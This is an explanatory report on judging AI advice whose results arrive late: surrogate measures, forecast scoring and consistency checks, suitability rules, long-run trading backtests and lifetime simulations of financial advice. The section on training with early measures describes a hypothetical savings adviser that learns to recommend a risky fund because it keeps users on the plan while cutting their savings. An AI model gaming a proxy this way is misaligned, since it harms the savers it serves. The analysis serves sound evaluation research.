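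No published experiment appears to have validated an early measure for an AI assistant against its users' later welfare. *Position* (2026) recommends asking willing users follow-up questions days or weeks later, and training on the answers only where researchers have validated them. The AISI follow-up could supply the experimental data for a surrogate index, since it measured people's well-being and whether they had followed the advice. Researchers would still have to link those measurements to how people were doing years later.

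Simulated users would not remove this need. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that estimating long-term effects with them requires two surrogate steps. For the savings adviser, the simulation would have to predict who keeps to the plan, and keeping to the plan would have to predict savings. An error in either step can make the final estimate wrong.

### New models and training can break the link

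A developer might validate an early measure with one model and then use it to evaluate the next. This is reasonable if both models help people in the same way. But if the old adviser kept people in the plan by setting affordable payments, and the new one does it by recommending exciting funds, five years of good results from the old adviser don't show that the measure works for the new one. The experts at the platform workshop similarly found that, for their own products, a surrogate learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking.

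Training on the early measure creates a further problem, even with the same model. Suppose the savings adviser can either set affordable payments, which would raise the share of people who keep to the plan from 40% to 55%, or recommend the risky fund, which would raise it to 60%. The surrogate index correctly predicts a gain of 900 from affordable payments, but it predicts a gain of 1,200 from the risky fund, where the true effect is a loss of 600.

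If the adviser rarely recommended the risky fund before training, a study done then would have found that keeping to the plan predicted savings well. Training that rewards the adviser for every user who keeps to the plan would then make the risky recommendation more common, because users who receive it keep to the plan more often. Keeping to the plan would no longer predict savings as well, because the developer had trained on it. Training on immediate ratings has the same weakness, and waiting three months to collect the reward doesn't remove it.

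Sigerson and colleagues describe a comparable case in which activity after 7 days predicts activity after 60. A company could raise 7-day activity by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, without making them more interested in the product.

Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some early measures out of training and using them only for evaluation. For the savings adviser, these could include fees, the riskiness of the fund and whether users understand that they could lose money. If more people keep to the plan but these measures get worse, the developer should not count the change as an improvement. Developers can check this before the late outcome is known, but only if someone has thought of the right measures.

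Developers should also keep following a randomly assigned group from some of their early trials. Even if the model is no longer in use by then, the five-year results can show whether people who kept to the plan ended up with more money, and whether that was still true when the adviser had been trained to keep them on it.

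## Forecasts graded before the event has happened

An evaluator can measure a surrogate outcome early, but for some questions, such as what house prices will do over the next twenty years, there may be nothing useful to measure for a long time. Forecasts are a good test case for this kind of judgement because each one has a date when it can be checked. Researchers have also developed ways to grade a forecast before that date.

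### How to score a forecast once the outcome is known

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(f − x)²

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% always scores 0.25.

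Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain the event will happen. Scores also depend on how easy the questions are. If 12% of the events in a test happen, a forecaster who gives each one 12% will average about 0.11 without knowing anything about any particular event. Evaluators therefore need to compare forecasters on the same questions, or against a forecast that uses only the base rate (how often such events happen).

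### Human forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from studying human forecasters. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Participants estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives average Brier scores.

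| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores got worse over longer horizons on both topics, partly because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder at any level of skill. The gap between the forecasters' scores and the base rate's is a better measure of skill. On borders, the forecasters' scores were about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about 12% lower at 25 years. The nuclear experts' score was still half the base rate's at 25 years. This comparison puts the forecasters at a disadvantage, because the base rate was calculated from the actual outcomes,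 which nobody could have known in advance.

The nuclear experts' 25-year forecasts averaged 72% for countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% for those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than the other participants.

However, the nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Pakistan's first tests followed India's in the same year, so the three cases were not all independent. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance. On the other hand, participants spent only about a minute on each country, and they had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. More time and a finer scale might have improved their scores. The study is good evidence that people can predict some things 25 years ahead, but it can't show how many.

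It also illustrates how an adviser that underestimates the risk of a rare disaster will look accurate in most tests until the disaster happens. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average. The others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the nuclear experts scored better. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of no such attack in 25 years.

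Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which is −ln(f) if an event given probability f happens. If a disaster occurs, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 4.6, twice as bad as the 2.3 of one who gave it 10%. Their Brier scores would be much closer, at 0.98 and 0.81. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a small risk, but it can't show the true risk when nothing has happened.

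### Why there is so little long-range evidence

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it difficult to learn much from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to check. A 1964 forecast, for example, said that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and most forecasting exercises had no simple method to compare the forecasts with. In some cases, nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts.

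There is better evidence for forecasts made about a year ahead. *how feasible is long range forecasting*, a forum thread about Muehlhauser's review, reproduces his summary of results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did little better than chance at assigning the correct answer a probability above 50%. "Superforecasters", the tournament's most accurate participants, did much better than chance and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

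One commenter in the thread explains why curves of this kind can be misleading. Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of striking a region during a given year. If none has struck by the end of November, the chance of one by the end of the year falls to about 6%. The forecaster can now be 94% confident that none will strike, although earthquakes in December are no easier to predict than they were in January. To measure only the effect of forecasting further ahead, evaluators should keep the period the same length, for example by asking about a single month both one month and twelve months beforehand.

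### Testing models on past events can leak the answers

Language models that can make 25-year forecasts have existed for only a few years, so none has a track record of them. An evaluator could instead ask a current model to forecast from the viewpoint of 2001 and check its answers against what happened by 2026. The problem with this method, called backtesting, is that the model's training data probably describes the outcomes.

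Even partial leakage can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. Suppose the answers to 30% of the test questions leaked into a model's training data, and the model scores 0.01 on those questions and 0.20 on the rest. Its average is 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.14. An evaluator who didn't know about the leak would take 0.14 as a measure of the model's forecasting ability.

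A safer method is to use only events that happened after the model's training data ended. Telling the model to ignore what it knows isn't reliable, because the evaluator can't check whether it has done so. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the safer method in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, with questions that resolved between May and August 2024. They note that backtesting is difficult without clear information about what a model's training data contain. If the model can search the web, the evaluator also has to block pages written after the date of the supposed forecast.

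The choice of questions can also leak information. If researchers write questions from news articles, most of the answers tend to be yes, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. A model could then score well by leaning towards yes. Paleka and colleagues reduced this bias by having a language model change key details, such as the people or places in a question.

Using only recent events prevents most leakage, but it limits how far ahead the tested forecasts can extend. A clean 25-year test would need a model trained only on text from before 2001, which would be very different from the models people now ask for advice. Using recent events also favours models with more recent training data. A weaker model trained up to April may beat a stronger one trained up to the previous October just because its training data includes six more months of news. Tests of trading strategies on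 past prices have similar problems.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Another approach is to look for contradictions between a model's forecasts, which requires no knowledge of the outcomes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for tasks where nobody can tell whether an answer is correct. They found, for example, that GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sports record would improve and then worsen in later years. A record can't get worse, so at least one of those forecasts had to be wrong.

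Paleka and colleagues developed ten consistency checks for probabilities. Four of them are below, with F for the model's forecast.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | F(A) + F(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(A) = F(A in other words) |
| Consequence | If A implies B, F(A) is no higher than F(B) |
| Conditional probability | F(A) × F(B if A happens) = F(A and B) |

One measure of the size of a contradiction between forecasts is how much money a bettor could win from it. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its negation, and bets at those prices. A bettor sells it two tickets, one that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. The model pays 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and gets back 1 whatever happens, so it loses 0.1. The bettor's guaranteed profit is called arbitrage.

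The same method works for dates. An event that happens by 2028 has also happened by 2030, so "by 2028" can't be more likely than "by 2030". If a model gives 0.4 to the first and 0.3 to the second, a bettor can sell it the 2028 ticket for 0.4 and buy the 2030 ticket from it for 0.3, so the model loses 0.1. If the event happens by 2028, or doesn't happen by 2030, the tickets cancel out and the loss stays at 0.1. If it happens in between, the model loses another 1.

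In practice, Paleka and colleagues use a more complicated betting rule that gives more weight to contradictions near 0 and 1. For the negation check, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln[√(F(A) × (1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A)) × F(not A))]

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 give a V of about 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to a number 0.1 away from 1, but their V is nearly six times as large. The larger V makes sense because the difference between 1% and 11% usually matters more to a decision than the difference between 50% and 60%.

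Some useful checks are less strict. If a risk is the same every year, a 20% chance over five years implies 1 − 0.8² = 36% over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% over 25. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most people who gave a five-year risk of 10% or more raised it for longer periods by less than this formula implies. The nuclear experts, who were also the most accurate, came closest to the formula. But risks can rise or fall over time, so a departure from the formula is a reason to ask for an explanation, not proof of a mistake.

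### How well consistency predicted accuracy

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different instructions. They measured each forecaster's inconsistency and compared it with the forecaster's Brier score after the questions had resolved. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that inconsistency predicted inaccuracy perfectly. The statistical measure compares each contradiction with the random variation expected from repeated simulations.

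| Predictor of a worse Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check, betting measure | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check, betting measure | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks, betting measure | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| All ten checks, statistical measure | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ten checks together predicted accuracy fairly well, but they predicted the betting measure only slightly better than a general knowledge test did. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because better models are better at both forecasting and logic. The checks still help an evaluator rank very different models, but they are less useful for judging whether a particular model's forecast is right. There were also few forecasters. With twelve independent forecasters, for example, a correlation of 0.62 would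 have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.88, and different versions of the same model are not independent.

The conditional probability check is more promising, because its result was strong on both sets of questions. A related check with three events also did well, at 0.78 and 0.75, possibly because these checks are harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and also passes six of the other nine checks. But that forecaster fails the conditional check, because the probability of both events happening should be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, not 0.5.

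Failing a consistency check shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but a forecaster can pass all ten checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose a pension adviser assumes that shares will return 15% every year and correctly works out all its probabilities from that. Its forecasts will be consistent with each other, but clients who rely on them will save far too little.

Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. This improved consistency on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks, or accuracy. Evaluators should keep some checks out of training, as with the savings adviser's early measures, and these should include checks that involve conditional probabilities.

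These results all come from questions that resolved within months. To test longer forecasts, the researchers also wrote 900 questions that resolve by or in 2028 and turned them into 3,000 consistency checks. Evaluators can use these checks to compare models now, and if they save the forecasts, they can test in 2028 whether the more consistent models were more accurate several years ahead. They should record when each model answered, because a model released in late 2026 would be forecasting over a much shorter period than GPT-4o was in 2024. Even a good result would cover only about four years, well short of the thirty that matter for a pension.

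### Grading forecasters on each other's forecasts

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward people for careful forecasts when nobody will know the answer for decades, if ever. An organiser puts skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to work hard and report an honest estimate.

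The researchers tested the incentive on questions whose answers would be known within a month. In early June 2021, they randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group had a prize draw that didn't depend on their forecasts.

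The two competing groups had almost the same median error, −0.53 for those rewarded for accuracy and −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel (reciprocal scoring). The control group's was −0.34. These figures are in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person considered likely, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewarding accuracy directly.

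This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people about as well as an accuracy prize does. But the forecasts were for less than four weeks ahead, and the panel that people were trying to match was more accurate than any of the three groups. For a question about 2050, an organiser can't be sure that the panel's forecasts are accurate.

A second study shows how this can go wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how far each of 13 policies would reduce that number. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020. Some of their rankings agreed with later research, but others didn't, including their view that a three-week stay-at-home order would be the most effective single policy.

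Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the reported number was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. If the other team's median for 2020 was close to 280,000, a forecaster who correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have earned less by reporting that number.

Karger and colleagues' mathematical model shows when people have a reason to hide their real views. In essence, a forecaster's best answer is

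f = (α × T + π × M) / (α + π)

where T is their own estimate of the truth, M is what they expect others to say, α is how much they care about being right and π is the size of the reward for agreement. Someone who expects 400,000 deaths, thinks the others will say 280,000 and has a π three times as large as α will answer 310,000. The answer is honest only if T and M are the same, which the researchers' model ensures by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, while seven said they sometimes hadn't.

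*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, where ordinary scoring isn't possible. It would be much riskier to grade one language model by its agreement with other models, because models trained on much of the same text are likely to share mistakes, and two copies of the same model would agree even when both were wrong. It would be better to grade the model against a panel of people with good records on shorter-term questions, although they could share mistakes too.

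### A good forecast is only part of good advice

An adviser has to predict what would happen under each option, which is harder than predicting what will happen. Karger and colleagues point out that the difference between accurate forecasts with and without a policy may not be the policy's effect. Suppose a government would require masks only in a severe outbreak, which would kill 500,000 people without masks and 450,000 with them. A mild outbreak would kill 300,000. A good forecaster would predict 450,000 deaths if the government requires masks and 300,000 if it doesn't, even though masks would save 50,000 lives in a severe outbreak. To avoid this problem, the researchers asked forecasters to assume that each policy started immediately, with everything else unchanged.

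Nobody can check most of the forecasts, because they concern options that nobody took. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect of advice on a group, but not its effect on one person. Good advice also depends on what the person receiving it wants. Two people can agree that a fund has a 20% chance of losing half its value in ten years, but only one of them may be able to afford that loss.

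Evaluators can still use forecasts to test part of an adviser's judgement. They could require a pension adviser to attach dated probabilities to its recommendations, such as the chance that the fund will fall by 20% within a year, that the client will still be paying in after two years, and that the savings will reach a certain amount by age 65. They could check the forecasts for contradictions immediately and score the early ones as results arrive. If an adviser does badly on the early forecasts, evaluators should not trust its later ones. Doing well on the early forecasts is weaker evidence about the later ones, because in Tetlock and colleagues' study the forecasts about borders clearly beat the base rate at ten years but only just beat it at 25.

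## Investment advice tested over months and over decades

US rules require brokers to have good reason to believe, when they make a recommendation, that it fits the client's circumstances, including how long the client can leave the money invested. Whether they meet this standard doesn't depend on how the investment turns out. Tests of AI systems in finance have mostly measured returns instead, often over a few months.

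### What the rules require of human advisers

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has long required recommendations to be suitable. Under its *2111. Suitability*, a broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation suits the customer's investment profile, which includes age, finances, risk tolerance and "investment time horizon". FINRA no longer applies this rule to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a newer federal rule that protects ordinary customers and lists the same facts about them. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires the broker to act in the customer's best interest "at the time the recommendation is made".

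The investment time horizon is a fact about the client, and it is roughly the outcome lag of the advice, because what matters is how much the money is worth when the client needs it. Suppose a share fund's yearly return, measured on a logarithmic scale so that years can be added together, averages 6% with a standard deviation of 18%. If the years are independent, the chance that the fund is worth less than its starting value after T years is

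P(loss) = Φ(−0.06 × √T / 0.18)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 32% after two years and 3% after thirty. The fund may therefore suit someone saving for retirement in thirty years, but not someone who needs a house deposit in two.

The fund is still risky over a long horizon. In the worst 1% of cases, each saver loses more than a third of their money. But the retirement saver has decades to save more or plan to retire later, while the house buyer has a fixed date and little time to recover.

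Regulation Best Interest also requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a series of trades is not excessive and serves the customer's interests, even if each trade is reasonable in isolation. An evaluator who applied the same standard to an AI agent that trades every day would have to examine its full record, because frequent trading can use up a client's money in fees without any single trade looking wrong.

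As of August 2026, the regulation's text didn't mention AI. It applies to brokers, dealers and the people who work for them, so a broker who passes on a chatbot's recommendation is still responsible for whether it fits the client. It is less clear who, if anyone, is responsible when a saver asks a general-purpose chatbot directly.

### An advantage that faded over twenty years

Many developers of AI trading systems have reported that their systems beat the market. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that several of these claims came from tests of less than a year on fewer than ten shares. They built a testing framework called FINSABER and used it to re-examine two systems, FinMem and FinAgent. Both use a language model to read news and prices, then decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share.

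The researchers first repeated a test covering October 2022 to April 2023, a period for which FinMem's developers had reported strong results. The table shows the total return over those six months.

| Share | Buy and hold | FinMem, as first reported | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20% | 62% | 5% | 20% |
| Netflix | 43% | 36% | 16% | 33% |
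| Amazon | −13% | 5% | −20% | 3% |
| Microsoft | 21% | 23% | 13% | −7% |

The reported returns average 32%, compared with 8% for buying and holding the four shares. In the reruns, FinMem averaged 4% with GPT-4o and 12% with GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and generally weaker model. A conclusion that depends on which of two related models makes the trades is not secure. Li and colleagues also found that extending the test by just two months changed the results substantially.

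They then extended the test to cover 2004 to 2024, or as much of that period as each share's history allowed. FinMem and FinAgent still had higher average annual returns than buy and hold on Tesla. On Netflix, buy and hold returned 24% a year, FinAgent 17% and FinMem 13%.

These four companies are a poor sample because people know in hindsight that they did well. The researchers therefore widened the test, using several methods to choose shares from companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including companies that later left the stock exchange. Each method covered between 63 and 91 different shares over the two decades. Besides buy and hold, the comparison strategies included simple trading rules, statistical forecasts and reinforcement learning.

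The next table shows results for two of these methods, one that chose shares at random and one that chose shares whose prices had recently risen. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that predicts prices from past prices.

| Strategy | Random shares: annual return | Random shares: Sharpe ratio | Rising shares: annual return | Rising shares: Sharpe ratio |
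|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent had the highest return on rising shares, but its low Sharpe ratio means that it took a lot of risk to get there. Li and colleagues checked how much of its return came from skill with a standard regression:

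R_s − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

Here R_s is the strategy's return, R_m is the market's return, R_f is the risk-free rate, β measures how strongly the strategy moves with the market, and ε is the unexplained remainder. α is the average return that market movements don't explain, and it is often taken as a measure of skill. FinAgent's α was 6.6%, but with a p-value of 0.35, it could easily have been due to luck.

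The systems also did badly in both sharply rising and sharply falling markets. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, FinAgent's average Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buy and hold. In years when the index fell by at least 20%, FinAgent's ratio was −0.38, compared with −0.28 for buy and hold. A six-month test can fall entirely within one kind of market and miss poor performance in another. Even a twenty-year test includes few crashes, and 2008 appears to be the only calendar year in the period when the index fell by at least 20%.

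GPT-4o's training data probably covered many of these events. This should have helped the AI systems, which makes their failure to beat simpler strategies more convincing. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and systems built on current models might do better.

### Why a few months of returns can't separate skill from luck

A live test avoids leakage, but it can't cover more time than has passed since it began. *When Agents Trade* (2025) introduced a live contest between AI trading agents, and the contest had been running for two months when the paper appeared. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and found that most had poor returns and managed risk badly. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that good scores on ordinary AI tests didn't carry over to live trading.

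Suppose a skilled strategy beats the market by 3 percentage points a year on average, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 15 points. The chance that it trails the market after T years is Φ(−3√T / 15).

| Length of test | Chance that the skilled strategy trails the market |
|---|---|
| Two months | 47% |
| Six months | 44% |
| Three years | 36% |
| Twenty years | 19% |

A two-month test is barely better than a coin toss at showing whether this strategy has an advantage. For the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the test would have to last (2 × 15 / 3)² = 100 years. If the yearly difference had a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 15, about 11 years would be enough. Li and colleagues cite a recommendation of at least three years of data for strategies that trade daily. That is a sensible minimum, but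 it would often be too short to detect modest skill.

Measuring returns daily instead of yearly doesn't make a six-month test more reliable. Six months contain about 126 trading days, but the average advantage per day is so small compared with the daily variation that it cancels out the benefit of having more observations. Testing more shares does help, though less than their number suggests, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

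Comparing several models also makes it more likely that one will do well by luck. If six models have no skill and their results are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will score in the top 5% of what luck alone would produce. Winning a short contest is therefore weak evidence that a model can invest well.

Short tests are equally weak evidence that a model can't invest. The poor returns in *AI-Trader* could partly reflect a bad few months. An evaluator can detect weak risk management more quickly, because it's visible on the first day if an agent has put all its money into one company's shares.

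### Testing whether advice fits the client

An evaluator can check whether advice responds to a client's circumstances without waiting for returns. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, asked four OpenAI models to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from 20 investment products. They varied the clients' age, income, debts, risk tolerance, investment timeline and other facts almost independently. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to predict each portfolio from these facts and measured how much each fact contributed.

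If s_j is the share of the prediction that depends on fact j, the concentration is

FC = Σ s_j²

The measure is 1 if only one fact matters, and 1/k if k facts matter equally. It was 0.78 for GPT-4o's allocation to shares, because the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the prediction. GPT-5.4's allocation depended more evenly on the different facts, with risk tolerance accounting for 55%. Age and investment timeline were generally secondary for both models. When the researchers required the models to search the web, most portfolios became more diversified, but those from the GPT-5.4 family also became more alike across clients.

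Ross and Lo argue that reasonable advisers can disagree about the right portfolio, but no reasonable adviser would base it almost entirely on one fact. Checking for this is a good way to find a fault without knowing the best portfolio, but it can't show that the remaining facts have the right influence. For example, an adviser that recommended more shares to people with shorter timelines would look as attentive to timelines as one that recommended fewer.

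The risk answer is also an unreliable basis for advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how willing they were to take financial risks. On a four-level scale, 41% gave a different answer the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, changing only the risk answer.

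The recommended proportion of shares changed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating the same question changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A separate test assigned each of 100 clients every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any of them, whatever their age, wealth or time horizon.

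Some of the changes in people's answers were probably real, especially as the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. To estimate how much weight an answer deserves, Bakshi and colleagues used a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

estimated attitude = m + λ(x − m), with λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where x is the client's answer and m is the answer one would predict from the client's other circumstances. The correlation between the two surveys, ρ, was 0.47, and the other circumstances explained a share R² of 0.21 of the variation in answers. This gives λ = 0.33, so when an answer changes by one level, the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude should change by about a third of a level.

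Some clients mean what they say, and discounting their answer can expose them to too much risk. When the researchers warned the models that the answer was unreliable, the average share allocation they recommended for clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. Asking one clarifying question worked better in a scripted test. When the client corrected the answer, the average difference in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a change. Real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted ones.

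The same design could directly test how advice responds to the time horizon. An evaluator would describe the same client twice, once needing the money in two years and once in thirty, and check whether the advice for the shorter deadline carries less risk. This would take minutes and would catch advice that shifts in the wrong direction, an error that Ross and Lo's measure can miss.

### Simulating a lifetime of advice

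Advice that looks reasonable once may still add up badly if someone follows it for forty years. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for help with spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to no later than 90. Each simulated year had four steps:

1. The program chose a request from someone of similar age, income and employment status, and inserted the simulated person's own figures.
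2. GPT-5.2 gave its advice.
3. A second model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. The program drew that year's wages, job changes and investment returns from a model based on US data, which determined the person's situation the following year.

If people followed the advice, almost all would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They would typically hold about 65% of their wealth in shares, gradually reducing that percentage after 45. A third of the real respondents held no shares, and more than a fifth in every age group had less than $10,000. The advice was an improvement by the broad principles of economic theory.

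Simulating a whole lifetime also revealed faults that are hard to see in a single answer. More than 98% of the withdrawals recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of the person's wealth, which follows a popular rule of thumb but leaves many people spending less than they could afford. When simulated people lost their jobs, the advice cut their spending by about half, even if they had enough savings to avoid the cut.

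GPT-5.2 also rarely recommended rebalancing. Suppose a client has 60% in shares and 40% in bonds, and the shares double in value while the bonds stay the same. Shares now make up 75% of the portfolio, so a portfolio that suited the client at first may now be too risky. According to FINRA, the suitability rule covers recommendations to hold an investment, but an adviser that never mentions the existing portfolio hasn't made such a recommendation. Evaluators therefore need to check what the advice leaves out as well as what it recommends.

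The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly and that future markets resemble past ones. Neither assumption will hold exactly, but evaluators can vary both, which they can't do with real clients. The researchers obtained similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Choosing between a smaller gain now and a larger one later

Choukhmane and colleagues also estimated how patient a person would have to be for GPT-5.2's advice to be ideal. They found a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which means that a benefit thirty years from now counts 2.7 times as much as the same benefit today. Most economic models give later benefits less weight than earlier ones. When the researchers used a more detailed request that explained the client's finances and the economic assumptions, the factor fell to 0.99. The estimate describes the advice and doesn't show what planning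 horizon OpenAI used in training. GPT-5.2 may have recommended extra saving because people tend to save less than they are told to.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In the main test, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller payment met the deadline. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose the smaller payment 95% to 100% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger payment about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options.

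The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the smaller Claude models passed by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons, and because results vary between tests. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, including several designed to reason at length, did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose 17 cents after one week over 20 cents after four, which, taken literally, implies an interest rate of more than 1,500% a year.

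A model's choices about a few cents don't show how it would plan a pension. An adviser's own patience matters less than whether it can take the client's into account. Someone with a terminal illness and someone aged 25 may both be right to reject the same savings plan, for opposite reasons. Deadline questions are useful because they have a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's patience. A model that gets them wrong is not ready to advise on a house deposit.

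### Suitable advice can lose money, and unsuitable advice can make it

A client who needs a deposit in two years has about a 68% chance of making money with the share fund described earlier. An evaluator who judged the advice by whether the client made money would therefore approve an unsuitable recommendation about two times in three.

Realised returns are still the right measure for a system whose developer claims it can beat the market, because the developer is promising a higher return. The test then needs to cover many years and a wide range of shares. Most savers instead need an adviser to recommend a portfolio that suits them and doesn't cost too much, and an evaluator can check both on the day of the advice.

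But suitability depends on assumptions about returns that may be wrong. If the fund's average return were 2% a year instead of 6%, the retirement saver's chance of a loss after thirty years would be 27% instead of 3%. An evaluator could not detect the mistake from facts about the client, and might not detect it from thirty years of returns either. The average of those returns would have a standard error of 18 / √30, or about 3.3 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the difference between the two assumptions. An evaluator should therefore ask the adviser to state the return it expects, and check whether the client could still afford to retire if the true average were several points lower.

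## Failed agent runs: when errors enter and when they show

An agent's mistake usually shows within the same run, unlike a poor choice of investment fund, which may take thirty years to show. Until the mistake shows, the agent keeps building on it.

### A constant chance of failure

In the simplest model of a long run, every step has the same chance of failing, p, and a single failure ruins the result, so the chance of completing n steps is (1 − p)^n. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes 37% of 100-step runs (0.99^100). It would need to be 99.9% reliable at each step to complete 90% of them.

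Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results, with human time in place of steps. If T is an agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

T is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's work. The horizon for a success rate q is T × ln q / ln 0.5, which gives 0.32 × T for 80% and about T/69 for 99%.

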